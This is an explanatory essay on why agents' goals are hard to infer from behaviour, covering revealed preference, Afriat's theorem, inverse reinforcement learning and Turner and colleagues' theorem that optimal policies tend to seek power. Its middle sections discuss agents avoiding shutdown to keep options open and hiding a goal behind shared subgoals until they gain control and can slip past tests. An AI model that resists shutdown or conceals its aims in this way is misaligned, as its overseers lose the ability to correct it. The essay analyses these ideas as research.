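# Why an agent's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour, and what this means for economic prediction

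## How goals, beliefs, constraints and reasoning together produce behaviour

Goal inference is the attempt to use an agent's behaviour to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Economists infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases, a method called revealed preference. Machine-learning researchers record a person performing a task and estimate what the person was trying to achieve. Goals are hard to infer because an action depends on the agent's goals, its beliefs, the options it has and how it reasons from these to a decision, while the observer usually sees little more than the action.

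A compact way to write this is

b = D(U, P, F)

where b is the behaviour. U is the utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes in which a higher number means more preferred, and it represents the agent's goal. P stands for the agent's beliefs, written as the probabilities it attaches to the ways the world might be. F is the feasible set, the options actually open to the agent given prices, income, time and rules. D is the decision procedure: whatever turns goals, beliefs and feasible options into action, errors included.

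In the textbook case D selects the option with the highest expected utility. For each option a in F, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome s by the probability it gives that outcome if it chooses a, adds up the results, and takes the option with the largest total:

choose the a in F that maximises Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

The general formula does not require this. D can equally be a habit, a rule of thumb or a botched calculation.

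An observer can usually see b and much of F, since prices, timetables and traffic laws are public, though a particular person's budget or permits may not be. The observer cannot see U, P or D. The boundaries between these terms are also partly a matter of convention. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon distinguished the alternatives open to an organism from the smaller set it considers, and he counted limits on computation among the constraints on choice, alongside physical limits such as an animal's top speed. It is simpler to include limits on thinking in D and keep F for what is objectively open.

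### One commuter, four explanations

A woman drives to work every morning. The short road takes 20 minutes; the long road takes 30 and runs beside a lake. An observer notes 200 trips, all of them by the long road. There are at least four ways to explain the record:

- She likes the view and thinks it well worth ten minutes.
- She wants to arrive quickly, but wrongly believes that roadworks still block the short road.
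- She wants to arrive quickly and knows that the short road is clear, but it crosses a private estate whose gate opens only for permit holders, and she has no permit.
- She would prefer the short road if she thought about it, and could use it, but she began driving the long way years ago and no longer makes a choice.

The explanations place the cause in U, P, F and D respectively, and each fits all 200 trips. Another 200 trips would not help distinguish them, because they all predict the same trip every morning as long as nothing changes.

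A little algebra shows how goals and beliefs trade off. Leave the gate and the habit aside, and let the view be worth v minutes of driving to her. She gives probability q to the short road being blocked, and running into a blockage would cost her an extra 25 minutes. In her own estimation the short road then costs 20 + 25q minutes and the long road 30 − v, so she takes the long road whenever

v + 25q > 10.

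We can infer only this inequality from the trips. It holds for a driver who values the view at 12 minutes and knows the road is clear, for one who doesn't value the view at all and thinks there is a 50% chance of a blockage, and for one with v = 5 and q = 0.3.

Her policy is a full description of what she would do in every situation, and the observer has recorded only part of it. The four explanations all fit that part but imply different behaviour in other situations. Suppose someone now puts up a sign at the junction to announce that the short road is open. If she reads and believes it, q falls to about zero, while U and F do not change.

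| Why she takes the long road | Where the cause lies | After the sign goes up | What would change her route |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the view | U | She stays on the long road | Dark winter mornings, with no view |
| She believes the short road is blocked | P | She switches the next morning | Any credible news that the road is clear |
| She has no permit | F | She stays on the long road | A permit |
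| Habit | D | She drives past the sign, and may switch some weeks later | A diversion that breaks the routine |

The driver with the false belief switches as soon as she sees the sign, so the observer can identify her at once. The driver acting from habit may switch later. The observer has to change something else to tell the lover of views from the driver without a permit. The sign's wording also matters. If it had said that the gate was now open to everybody, the driver without a permit would have switched too, and the observer could not have distinguished her from the misinformed driver.

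Even a well-chosen sign leaves some doubt about her goals. If she carries on along the lake, the observer can conclude that the view is worth more than ten minutes to her only if the sign changed her beliefs. She may not have read it, or she may distrust the council that put it up.

Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, describes the same ambiguity among voters. One voter wants the candidate who will do most for her own income. Another wants whatever is best for the whole economy, and uses her own pay, taxes and job as evidence of how the economy is doing. Both may vote against a government when their pay falls, the first because of her utility function and the second because of her model of the world.

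### What an observer has to know

How much an observer must find out about P and D depends on the kind of rationality they assume the agent has. Simon calls behaviour substantively rational if it is the option that best serves the agent's goal in the objective situation. To predict such behaviour, the observer needs to know only the agent's goal and the facts of the situation.

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) illustrates this with a diet problem. The task is to find the cheapest diet that keeps calories, protein, vitamins and minerals within set limits, given the price and composition of every food. The problem has one substantively rational solution, which a standard computation will find. If a shopper wants to eat adequately at the least cost, and is substantively rational, an observer can work out her basket from these facts alone. Her reasoning, D, is simply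 "take the best option", and her beliefs, P, match the facts. Economists often drop the requirement that P match the facts, and assume instead that people maximise expected utility on their own probabilities, right or wrong. As Simon notes, the word "objective" then needs qualifying, and the observer again needs to know the agent's beliefs.

Bounded rationality means choosing by methods that suit the goal within limits of knowledge, attention and computation. To predict such a choice, an observer must know what the agent "wants, knows, and can compute", in Simon's phrase, including how it conceives of the situation. The observer can ignore the objective situation, except where it shapes the agent's picture of it. The misinformed commuter, for example, turns onto the long road whatever the state of the short one. But predicting what happens after the choice does require knowing the objective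 situation. A driver who wrongly believes that the estate gate is open will set off down the short road and have to turn round.

Simon thought that people usually have reasons for what they do, and that much of what observers call irrational is better described as bounded rationality, because it comes from wrong facts, poor inferences or overlooked alternatives. These limits can show up even in very easy tasks. In one type of experiment he reviews, subjects are rewarded for correctly predicting the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Guessing X every time would be right 70% of the time, but subjects almost never do it. They try to extrapolate a pattern and so guess X about as often as it occurs, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. It is far more plausible that they want the reward and are treating a random sequence as a patterned one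 than that they enjoy guessing O, as an observer who insisted on substantive rationality would have to conclude. However, the guesses alone do not show whether the mistake lies in their beliefs or in their decision procedure.

The best-known boundedly rational procedure is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. In Simon's 1955 example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this "aspiration level", which rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. If she accepts $16,000, this shows that it was the first offer she found good enough, but not that she would turn down $25,000. The term "bounded rationality" first appeared later, in Simon's 1957 collection *Models of Man*, according to the introduction to a reprint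 of the 1955 article in Competition Policy International.

### Why attribute goals at all

It is seldom practical to avoid these unknowns by predicting behaviour from its physical causes instead of from goals. *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), explains why, using the example of a person playing chess against a computer. In principle, the player could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits (the "physical stance") or by following its program step by step (the "design stance"), but neither was feasible in practice even for the best programs of 1971. The player could still ask which move would be most rational given certain goals (U), constraints (F) and information (P), including misinformation. Dennett calls this the "intentional stance", and it amounts to setting D to "optimal".

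Dennett (1981) sets out the method in *True Believers*. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. Dennett applies this method to people, to most other mammals and, more modestly, to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He judges such attributions by whether they predict behaviour, regardless of whether a thermostat has an inner life.

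Predictions based on an agent's goals, beliefs, constraints and reasoning are often coarse. They will not give a stockbroker's exact trades, but they may make us very confident that he will not buy utilities today. In a typical chess position, they narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

Attributing goals to an agent also helps an observer predict its behaviour in conditions the observer has not yet seen. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar for food. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If training had taught the mouse a fixed link between stimuli and bodily movements, it should now jab its nose into empty air. An observer who supposes that it wants the food expects it to take a fifth step. Similarly, the commuter's observer can use a hypothesis about her goals and beliefs to predict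 what she will do once the sign is up, because a tally of 200 trips does not provide that prediction.

Attributing beliefs and goals to something can also tell us nothing new about it. Dennett observes that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and chose its beliefs and desires to match. Social scientists can do something similar with people. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) describes how they observe that some people buy insurance, then postulate an aversion to risk that makes the purchase reasonable. If others do not insure, the theorist can say that they are less averse. Such a goal starts to be useful when it predicts a choice other than the one it was inferred from.

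When someone does not act as expected, Dennett notes, observers first suppose that he had not heard or had not seen, or that he weighs his goals differently, and they question his rationality last. This is a sensible way to deal with acquaintances, but it protects the assumption of rationality from most tests, and observers still have to assume a person's goals to infer his beliefs and assume his beliefs to infer his goals. A man standing under a tree seems to believe that it is raining if we assume he wants to stay dry, and his standing there is evidence that he wants to stay dry if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth, which is another assumption about his goals.

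Dennett breaks the circle by holding that, in general, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances, because evolution has designed them well. This is a normative assumption about which goals or kinds of reasoning are reasonable, and behaviour alone cannot supply it. It rules out many bizarre interpretations but helps little with the commuter, since enjoying a lake and trusting an old report of roadworks are both reasonable. Dennett grants that two rival interpretations of a person may work about equally well, but considers radical cases practically negligible for human beings. He borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded text is less likely to fit two unrelated decipherings. The comparison suits a whole life observed from many sides, but two hundred identical mornings provide little evidence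 for choosing between interpretations.

Economists mostly work with records of that narrower kind, yet some of their predictions succeed. Dennett attributes this to people being, in general, good approximations of the ideal operator in a market. Simon attributes it mainly to auxiliary assumptions, the premises about goals, beliefs or constraints that theorists add to rationality before they can predict anything. Two separate questions underlie this disagreement. The first is when an observer can recover U from b. This is a question of identification, because an unknown quantity is identified when the data, however plentiful, are compatible with only one value of it. The second is what an observer can predict without knowing U, which matters when U can never be recovered or can't be recovered from the data at hand.

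## How much behaviour varies from one possible goal to another

Suppose an observer knows everything about an agent except its goal, U in the notation b = D(U, P, F). The agent is fully rational, its beliefs match the facts, and the observer can see every option open to it. How well the observer can predict the agent's behaviour, b, then depends on how much b varies across the goals the observer is prepared to consider.

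### When any goal is possible

If the observer allows every possible goal, rationality excludes nothing. The computer scientist Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, sets out a simple construction that proves it. Take any policy, and let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

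An agent scores 1, the maximum, at each step where it follows the policy, and a point less at any step where it doesn't. Following the policy therefore maximises U, whatever the policy is.

The commuter who drives to work by the lake gets one point under this scheme for every morning she takes the long road. Her 200 trips earn 200 points, more than any other record would. If she had alternated between the roads, or tossed a coin each morning, a different utility function would have fitted just as well. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible records of 200 mornings, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and each is the best possible record for some goal. Her past trips don't help predict the next one either, because some utility functions that fit all 200 trips reward the long road tomorrow and others reward the short road.

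Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to be trying to achieve anything, yet both maximise expected utility for a suitable U. He uses them to challenge a common reading of "coherence arguments". These arguments show that if an agent departs from expected utility theory, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and sometimes does better. It follows that an observer could describe a highly competent agent as maximising something. The arguments are often read as also showing that such an agent must have recognisable goals, but this doesn't follow, because the twitching robot can be described as maximising something too.

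The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from axioms about preferences. These axioms do restrict what an agent can prefer, but most of them concern lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If the world is deterministic and the observer sees only which history the agent brought about, the axioms require only that preferences be transitive, so an agent that prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. Any behaviour can meet this requirement, because the observer can always suppose that the agent ranks the history it chose above all the others. If the agent's decision procedure is also unknown, there are even more of these empty explanations, known as degenerate pairs of planner and reward.

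### What it costs to restrict the goals

One can reply that real agents care about simpler things than complete histories. Shah accepts that expected utility theory can become more interesting when the outcomes are world states, or snapshots of the world. Suppose the observer assumes that the commuter cares only about how soon she reaches her desk. If the short road is open and she knows it, the observer can predict that she will take it every morning, and a single trip by the lake would refute the assumption.

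Restricting goals also gives the coherence arguments some force. Imagine a trader who swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for the same apple, paying a penny each time. She ends up with her original apple and three pence less. If she knew what she was doing, she can't have had a goal that depends only on her final holdings and counts more money as better. A goal that covers histories can easily explain her trades, because she may enjoy swapping fruit.

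The observer will be wrong about agents whose goals don't fit the restriction. A driver who likes the lake cares about the journey as well as the arrival. People want to keep their promises, or to climb a mountain rather than be flown to the top. Shah objects that utility functions over snapshots miss some of what matters, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system has one. The observer can add the scenery or the promise to the description of the state, but each addition makes more behaviour consistent with the theory, and a state that records the whole past amounts to a history.

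Assuming that an agent is rational doesn't limit which goals it might have, so the observer has to rule goals out using knowledge of the agent. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitches, but points out that this is an empirical fact about the people who build machines. An economist who assumes that a firm wants profit is also relying on facts about owners, lenders and competitors. Much of the economist's predictive power comes from these auxiliary assumptions. In *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, Zambrano likewise concludes that, for individual choice, how much the hypothesis of expected utility maximisation predicts depends critically on what the analyst knows about the decision maker's problem.

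### Games

Even in games, where each player has to take account of the others, Ledyard (1986) concluded in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium* that "almost anything" could be an equilibrium of some game. In a Bayesian game, players have private information, such as how much a painting is worth to them, and attach probabilities to what the others know. Their strategies form a Bayes equilibrium if each player maximises expected utility given what the others are doing.

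The exception is dominated strategies, those for which some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Ledyard proves that in a Bayesian game where the players' prior probabilities are all positive, any combination of undominated strategies is an equilibrium under some increasing transformation of each player's utility function. Such a transformation preserves the player's ranking of outcomes but can change the gaps in utility between them, and so which risks she is willing to take. An observer may therefore know the rules, the players' beliefs and how each player ranks the outcomes, and still be able to exclude only dominated strategies.

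For example, a bidder at an auction values a painting at £100, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. She thinks a bid of £60 has a 40% chance of winning and a bid of £90 has a 90% chance. If her utility is her profit in pounds, £60 is better, because its expected profit is 0.4 × £40 = £16, against 0.9 × £10 = £9 for the higher bid. If her utility is the square root of her profit, £90 is better, with an expected utility of about 2.85 against 2.53. She prefers more money to less in both cases. But a bid of £110 can only win the painting at a loss, so staying out dominates it and no increasing transformation can make it sensible.

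Ledyard credits the research to an "intransigent referee" who would not accept that the behaviour proposed in an earlier paper by Ledyard and Easley was reasonable. The result suggests that such a referee has little basis for calling behaviour unreasonable if it is not dominated and nobody knows the players' attitudes to risk.

How much behaviour dominance rules out depends on the rules of the game. If the winner of the auction pays the second-highest bid instead of her own, bidding exactly £100 dominates every other bid, so the observer can predict the bid without knowing the bidder's attitude to risk. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which concerns total demand in a market, rules out about as little as Ledyard's result.

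### Actions that serve many goals

So far the observer has looked for behaviour that makes sense under no goal. Asking which behaviour makes sense under most goals is often more useful. Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with one end state to the left and three to the right. It wants to reach one of the four and cannot turn back. The observer knows where each end state is but not which one the agent wants, and all four are equally likely.

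The observer should predict that the agent will go right, with probability 3/4. But seeing it go right rules out only one of the four goals. If it goes left, which the observer thought unlikely, the observer can be certain of its goal.

We can measure this in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Because each goal leads to exactly one action here, seeing an action that had probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits about the goal. "Right" gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits and "left" gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits, well short of the 2 bits the observer needs. Changing the number of end states on each side shows the pattern:

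| End states on the left and right | Probability of "right" | Bits from seeing "right" | Bits from seeing "left" | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 75% | 0.415 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 99 | 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The easier an action is to predict without knowing an agent's goal, the less an observer learns about the goal from seeing it. Actions that vary more from one goal to another are more informative, but harder to predict. For example, people in a burning building will head for the exits almost whatever their goals are, so an observer who correctly predicts this learns almost nothing about those goals.

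These figures depend on all the end states being equally likely to be the goal, and nothing on the map shows that they are. If the observer had reason to give the left-hand state a probability of 70%, they would do better to predict "left" and would learn more from seeing "right".

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of the argument from the fork. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. The agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards at some rate. The reward function is its goal, and the agent always follows an optimal policy.

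In the paper's main example, the agent can go left, go right or enter a state it can never leave, which represents being shut down. The left and right regions are alike except that the right one offers an extra option. The agent can stay for good in only one state on the left, but in two on the right. If we relabel the states, everything the agent could do on the left has a match on the right, so the right region "contains a copy" of the left one.

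The proof uses this relabelling. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts makes going right strictly better, because the agent can then collect on the right the rewards that made left better. Each reward function that favours left is paired in this way with a different one that favours right, so at most half of the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that optimal policies "tend to" go right. In the fork example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states, and 18 of them put the highest reward on the right.

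This result holds at any discount rate, but it requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. They also prove a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes when the larger contains a copy of the smaller. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring system.

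They also define the power of a state, which is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged across many possible reward functions. If the reward of every state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. This definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to only 2/3, but north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

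The theorem is hard to apply to real agents, partly because it assumes that an agent sees the whole state of the world and acts optimally. Real agents rarely do either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but expect their main conclusions to generalise. A chapter of Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

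A more basic problem is that the theorem counts reward functions without establishing how likely they are. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers an agent that will shut itself down because it values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values among the states would make it do something else, but it acts on the values it has. To predict its behaviour by counting rearrangements, we would need to believe that it was equally likely to have ended up with any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

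The count also depends on how finely we divide up the states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over entering either of the other regions. If we accept this, designers could keep such agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead say that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then it was a mistake to count them separately, and it may also have been a mistake to count shutdown as only one state. The fork has the same weakness, because if we divide the left-hand end state into ten rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, and count each as a possible goal, the prediction switches to "left" with probability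 10/13.

I find this the most damaging objection for anyone who wants a probability out of the theorem.

The proof still holds, and it still identifies which actions leave room for many goals. But going from "most reward functions" to "most agents" requires a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have and which differences between states matter to them.

Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Money is useful for almost anything, but to predict whether someone will pursue it, an observer also has to consider what else that person wants and what they would have to give up.

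### Ends hidden behind shared subgoals

When the same steps serve many goals, an agent can pursue its final goal for a long time without revealing it. Suppose an agent has to take a hundred steps down a corridor to reach a fork, whichever end state it wants. Each step has probability 1 under every goal, so all hundred together provide log₂ 1 = 0 bits about the agent's destination.

Similarly, a woman who saves a third of her salary for ten years may want to buy a house, retire early or run for office, since all three require money. An observer learns especially little about her purpose while she holds money, because she can later exchange it for almost anything. Less convertible assets are more informative. If she puts her savings into a pension that she cannot touch until she is 60, she is probably not about to buy a house, and if she exchanges some of them for yen, she may be planning a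 trip to Japan.

Shared subgoals also make it easy to hide a goal on purpose. A bookkeeper who plans to embezzle and one who plans an honest career both have reason to arrive on time, learn the accounts and earn the owner's trust. They may behave identically until one of them has sole control of the bank account. The owner could try to tell them apart earlier by leaving some cash unguarded. This would catch an embezzler willing to take a small sum, but a patient one would leave the cash alone because she suspects a test or is waiting for a larger sum.

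## What choices reveal if the chooser is fully rational

Revealed preference dates from 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on observable purchases instead of utilities, which nobody could measure. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The inference assumes that she chose the best option she could afford, knew what she was buying, and has the same tastes from one purchase to the next.

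Samuelson's test of consistency, which economists call the weak axiom, compares two bundles at a time. If she buys A when she can afford B, she must never buy B when she can afford A. The test misses some contradictions. Suppose a shopper has £2 a day and buys drinks by weight, at these prices per kilo:

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | 1 kg of tea |
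| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | 1 kg of coffee |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | 1 kg of cocoa |

Suppose a shopper's purchases show that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. No utility function can represent these preferences, yet she never reverses a choice between two drinks. When she chooses coffee over cocoa on Tuesday, for example, she can't afford a kilo of tea. Her choices therefore satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out only direct reversals. In 1950 the Dutch-American economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of any length, which excludes such cycles.

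### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

Economists now mostly use a version that allows ties, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Let pᵗ be the prices at purchase t and xᵗ the bundle she bought, and write pᵗ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Then

- xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ if pᵗ·xˢ ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ, so that she could have afforded xˢ;
- xᵗ is strictly revealed preferred to xˢ if pᵗ·xˢ < pᵗ·xᵗ, so that she would have had money left over.

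The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict preference. A shopper who maximises utility can't produce such a chain, because utility would never rise along it and would fall at the strict preference, so the bundle would have to give less utility than itself.

The strict link depends on an assumption about her goal. She had enough money to buy xˢ and a little more, and the observer has to assume that she would have preferred that to xˢ alone. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some assumption like this, any purchases fit the theory, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

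The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. His theorem applies to any finite set of purchases, and it shows that four statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranking fits the purchases, and under it there is always a slightly different bundle that she would like better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).
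4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases, which means that nothing she could have afforded had a higher utility than what she bought.

The third statement contains Afriat's inequalities. The number uᵗ is the utility of the bundle she bought at purchase t, and pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more the other bundle, xˢ, would have cost her at that time. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains that Hal Varian interpreted λᵗ as the marginal utility of income, or what one more pound was worth to her. Each inequality therefore means that the utility she would gain from having xˢ instead of xᵗ can't exceed the value to her of the extra money xˢ would have cost. If xˢ would have cost no more than xᵗ, it can't be better.

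Anyone who finds such numbers can build a utility function from them:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) states that checking GARP for N purchases takes on the order of N³ steps, which is quick even for a thousand purchases. Real shoppers sometimes fail the test, and economists have ways to measure by how much. Passing it shows only that at least one utility function fits the purchases, and usually a great many do.

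### Two budgets and two utility functions

Suppose rice costs £1 a kilo and beans cost £2. A shopper spends £6 on 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. Later the prices swap, and she spends £6 on 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans. Each time, the other bundle would have cost £9, so she never chose between the two. Her purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) because they reveal no preference between the bundles, and so cannot form a cycle.

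Here are two utility functions that rationalise what she did, where x is kilos of rice and y kilos of beans:

- the square-root function, √x + √y;
- the minimum function, min(x + 2y, 2x + y).

Under the square-root function, (4, 1) has a utility of 3. This is the most she can get for £6 at the first prices, because a little extra spending on either good would add the same utility, a quarter of a unit per pound. Under the minimum function, (4, 1) has a utility of 6. No affordable bundle has more, because a bundle's utility never exceeds x + 2y, which is its cost at the first prices, and she had £6. The same reasoning applies to the second purchase, with the goods swapped.

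The functions rank (2.1, 2.1) and (4, 1) differently. The square-root function gives (2.1, 2.1) about 2.90 and (4, 1) 3, while the minimum function gives them 6.3 and 6. Her purchases can't show which ranking is hers, because (2.1, 2.1) costs £6.30 at either set of prices and she never had more than £6 to spend.

Under the minimum function, several other £6 bundles, such as (2, 2), would have suited her just as well as (4, 1), so the function may seem to explain too little. The sum of the two functions makes (4, 1) the single best £6 bundle, and it still ranks (2.1, 2.1) above (4, 1), by 9.2 to 9.

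Afriat's construction produces the minimum function if both u's are 6 and both λ's are 1. If we raise the second u to 8, the inequalities still hold and the construction gives min(x + 2y, 2x + y + 2), which fits the purchases and ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1). If the first u is 8 and the second is 6, the ranking reverses. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states the general rule that if the data do not reveal that one purchased bundle is at least as good as another, some preference that fits the data ranks the other one higher.

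### What more prices would settle

Her choice at new prices can reveal which of the two bundles she prefers. Suppose rice goes up to £1.10, beans stay at £2, and she has £6.51. She can now afford (2.1, 2.1), which costs exactly £6.51, or (4, 1), which costs £6.40. If the minimum function describes her preferences, she buys (2.1, 2.1), which reveals that she prefers it to (4, 1). If the square-root function describes them, she buys about (3.8, 1.2). That rules out the minimum function but doesn't rank the two bundles, since she bought neither.

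A chain of choices can rank (4, 1) and (2.1, 2.1). Suppose rice costs £2, beans cost £3, and the square-root shopper has £10.56. She buys about (3.17, 1.41), although she could have had (2.1, 2.1) for £10.50, so she prefers the new bundle to (2.1, 2.1). She also prefers (4, 1) to the new bundle, because she chose (4, 1) at the original prices, when the new bundle would have cost just under £6. She therefore prefers (4, 1) to (2.1, 2.1).

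Her purchases can show which of two bundles she prefers, but no amount of price variation will reveal how strongly she prefers it. If we square the square-root function, the value of (4, 1) rises from 3 to 9 and that of (2.1, 2.1) from about 2.9 to 8.4, but every bundle keeps its place in the ranking, so at any given prices she buys the same bundle as before. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order. As Ledyard's result on auctions showed, an observer who knows only the ranking also can't tell which risks she would take.

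Purchases can also fail to reveal the chooser's ranking. One person might regard red and white wine as interchangeable, with utility x + y for x bottles of red and y of white, while another dislikes having both in the house and cares only about the larger stock, with utility max(x, y). Both spend all their money on whichever is cheaper. The first person prefers a bottle of each to a bottle and a half of red, and the second prefers the reverse, but their purchases at fixed prices per bottle will never reveal this difference. This is why the fourth statement of Afriat's theorem can include concavity, which rules out such a dislike of mixtures, without making the theory any easier to refute. To recover the whole ranking, an observer has to assume that the chooser doesn't dislike mixtures and that her tastes are somewhat smooth, and also needs her purchases at every combination of prices and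 income.

### Rewards over time

Many choices matter mainly for where they lead, as in the Markov decision processes that Turner and colleagues studied. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour in such a process. In the idealised problem, the observer knows the agent's entire optimal policy and the rules by which each action leads from one state to the next.

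Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that fit. Take a reward R(s) for each state, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from there on. A policy π is optimal if and only if, in every state, the action it chooses leads to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action a leads to:

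(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains those under action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state. Like Afriat's inequalities, these inequalities are linear in the unknowns.

A reward of zero in every state turns the condition into 0 ≥ 0, so it fits every policy in every environment. It corresponds to the shopper's indifference between all bundles, which economists exclude by assuming that more is better. Ng and Russell instead selected, from the rewards that fit, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the researcher chooses the criterion, and the behaviour provides no evidence for that choice.

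If R fits, so does 2R, or R plus 5 in every state. Neither change matters much, because it amounts to a change of units or a payment that the agent receives whatever it does. Potential shaping is less innocent. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a long run of steps, the Φ the agent gains on entering each state cancels the Φ it loses on leaving, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't change where it started, so its best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

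For example, a student can walk to the library, one step from home, where she collects a reward of 6. Or she can take two steps, through the park, to a café where she collects 10. The walk ends at either place. With γ = 0.9, the café is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her, so she goes there. Now let Φ be 9 in the park and 0 everywhere else:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From home to the library | 6 | 6 |
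| From home to the park | 0 | 8.1 |
| Staying in the park for a step | 0 | −0.9 |
| From the park to the café | 10 | 1 |
| Total for the café trip if γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total for the café trip if γ = 0.5 | 5 | 8.6 |

An observer who recovered the shaped reward would think she loves arriving in the park and hardly cares about the café. At γ = 0.9, the observer would still predict her walks correctly. At γ = 0.5, a student with the original reward would go to the library, since 6 is more than 5, but one with the shaped reward would still go to the café.

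### Watching the agent in several environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide these ambiguities according to whether an experiment could remove them. Representational unidentifiability covers the zero reward and rewards that differ only in scale or by an added constant. For instance, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, and Amin and Singh see no reason to distinguish them. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment the observer hasn't tried. A psychologist studying a mouse can deal with it by putting the mouse in another maze.

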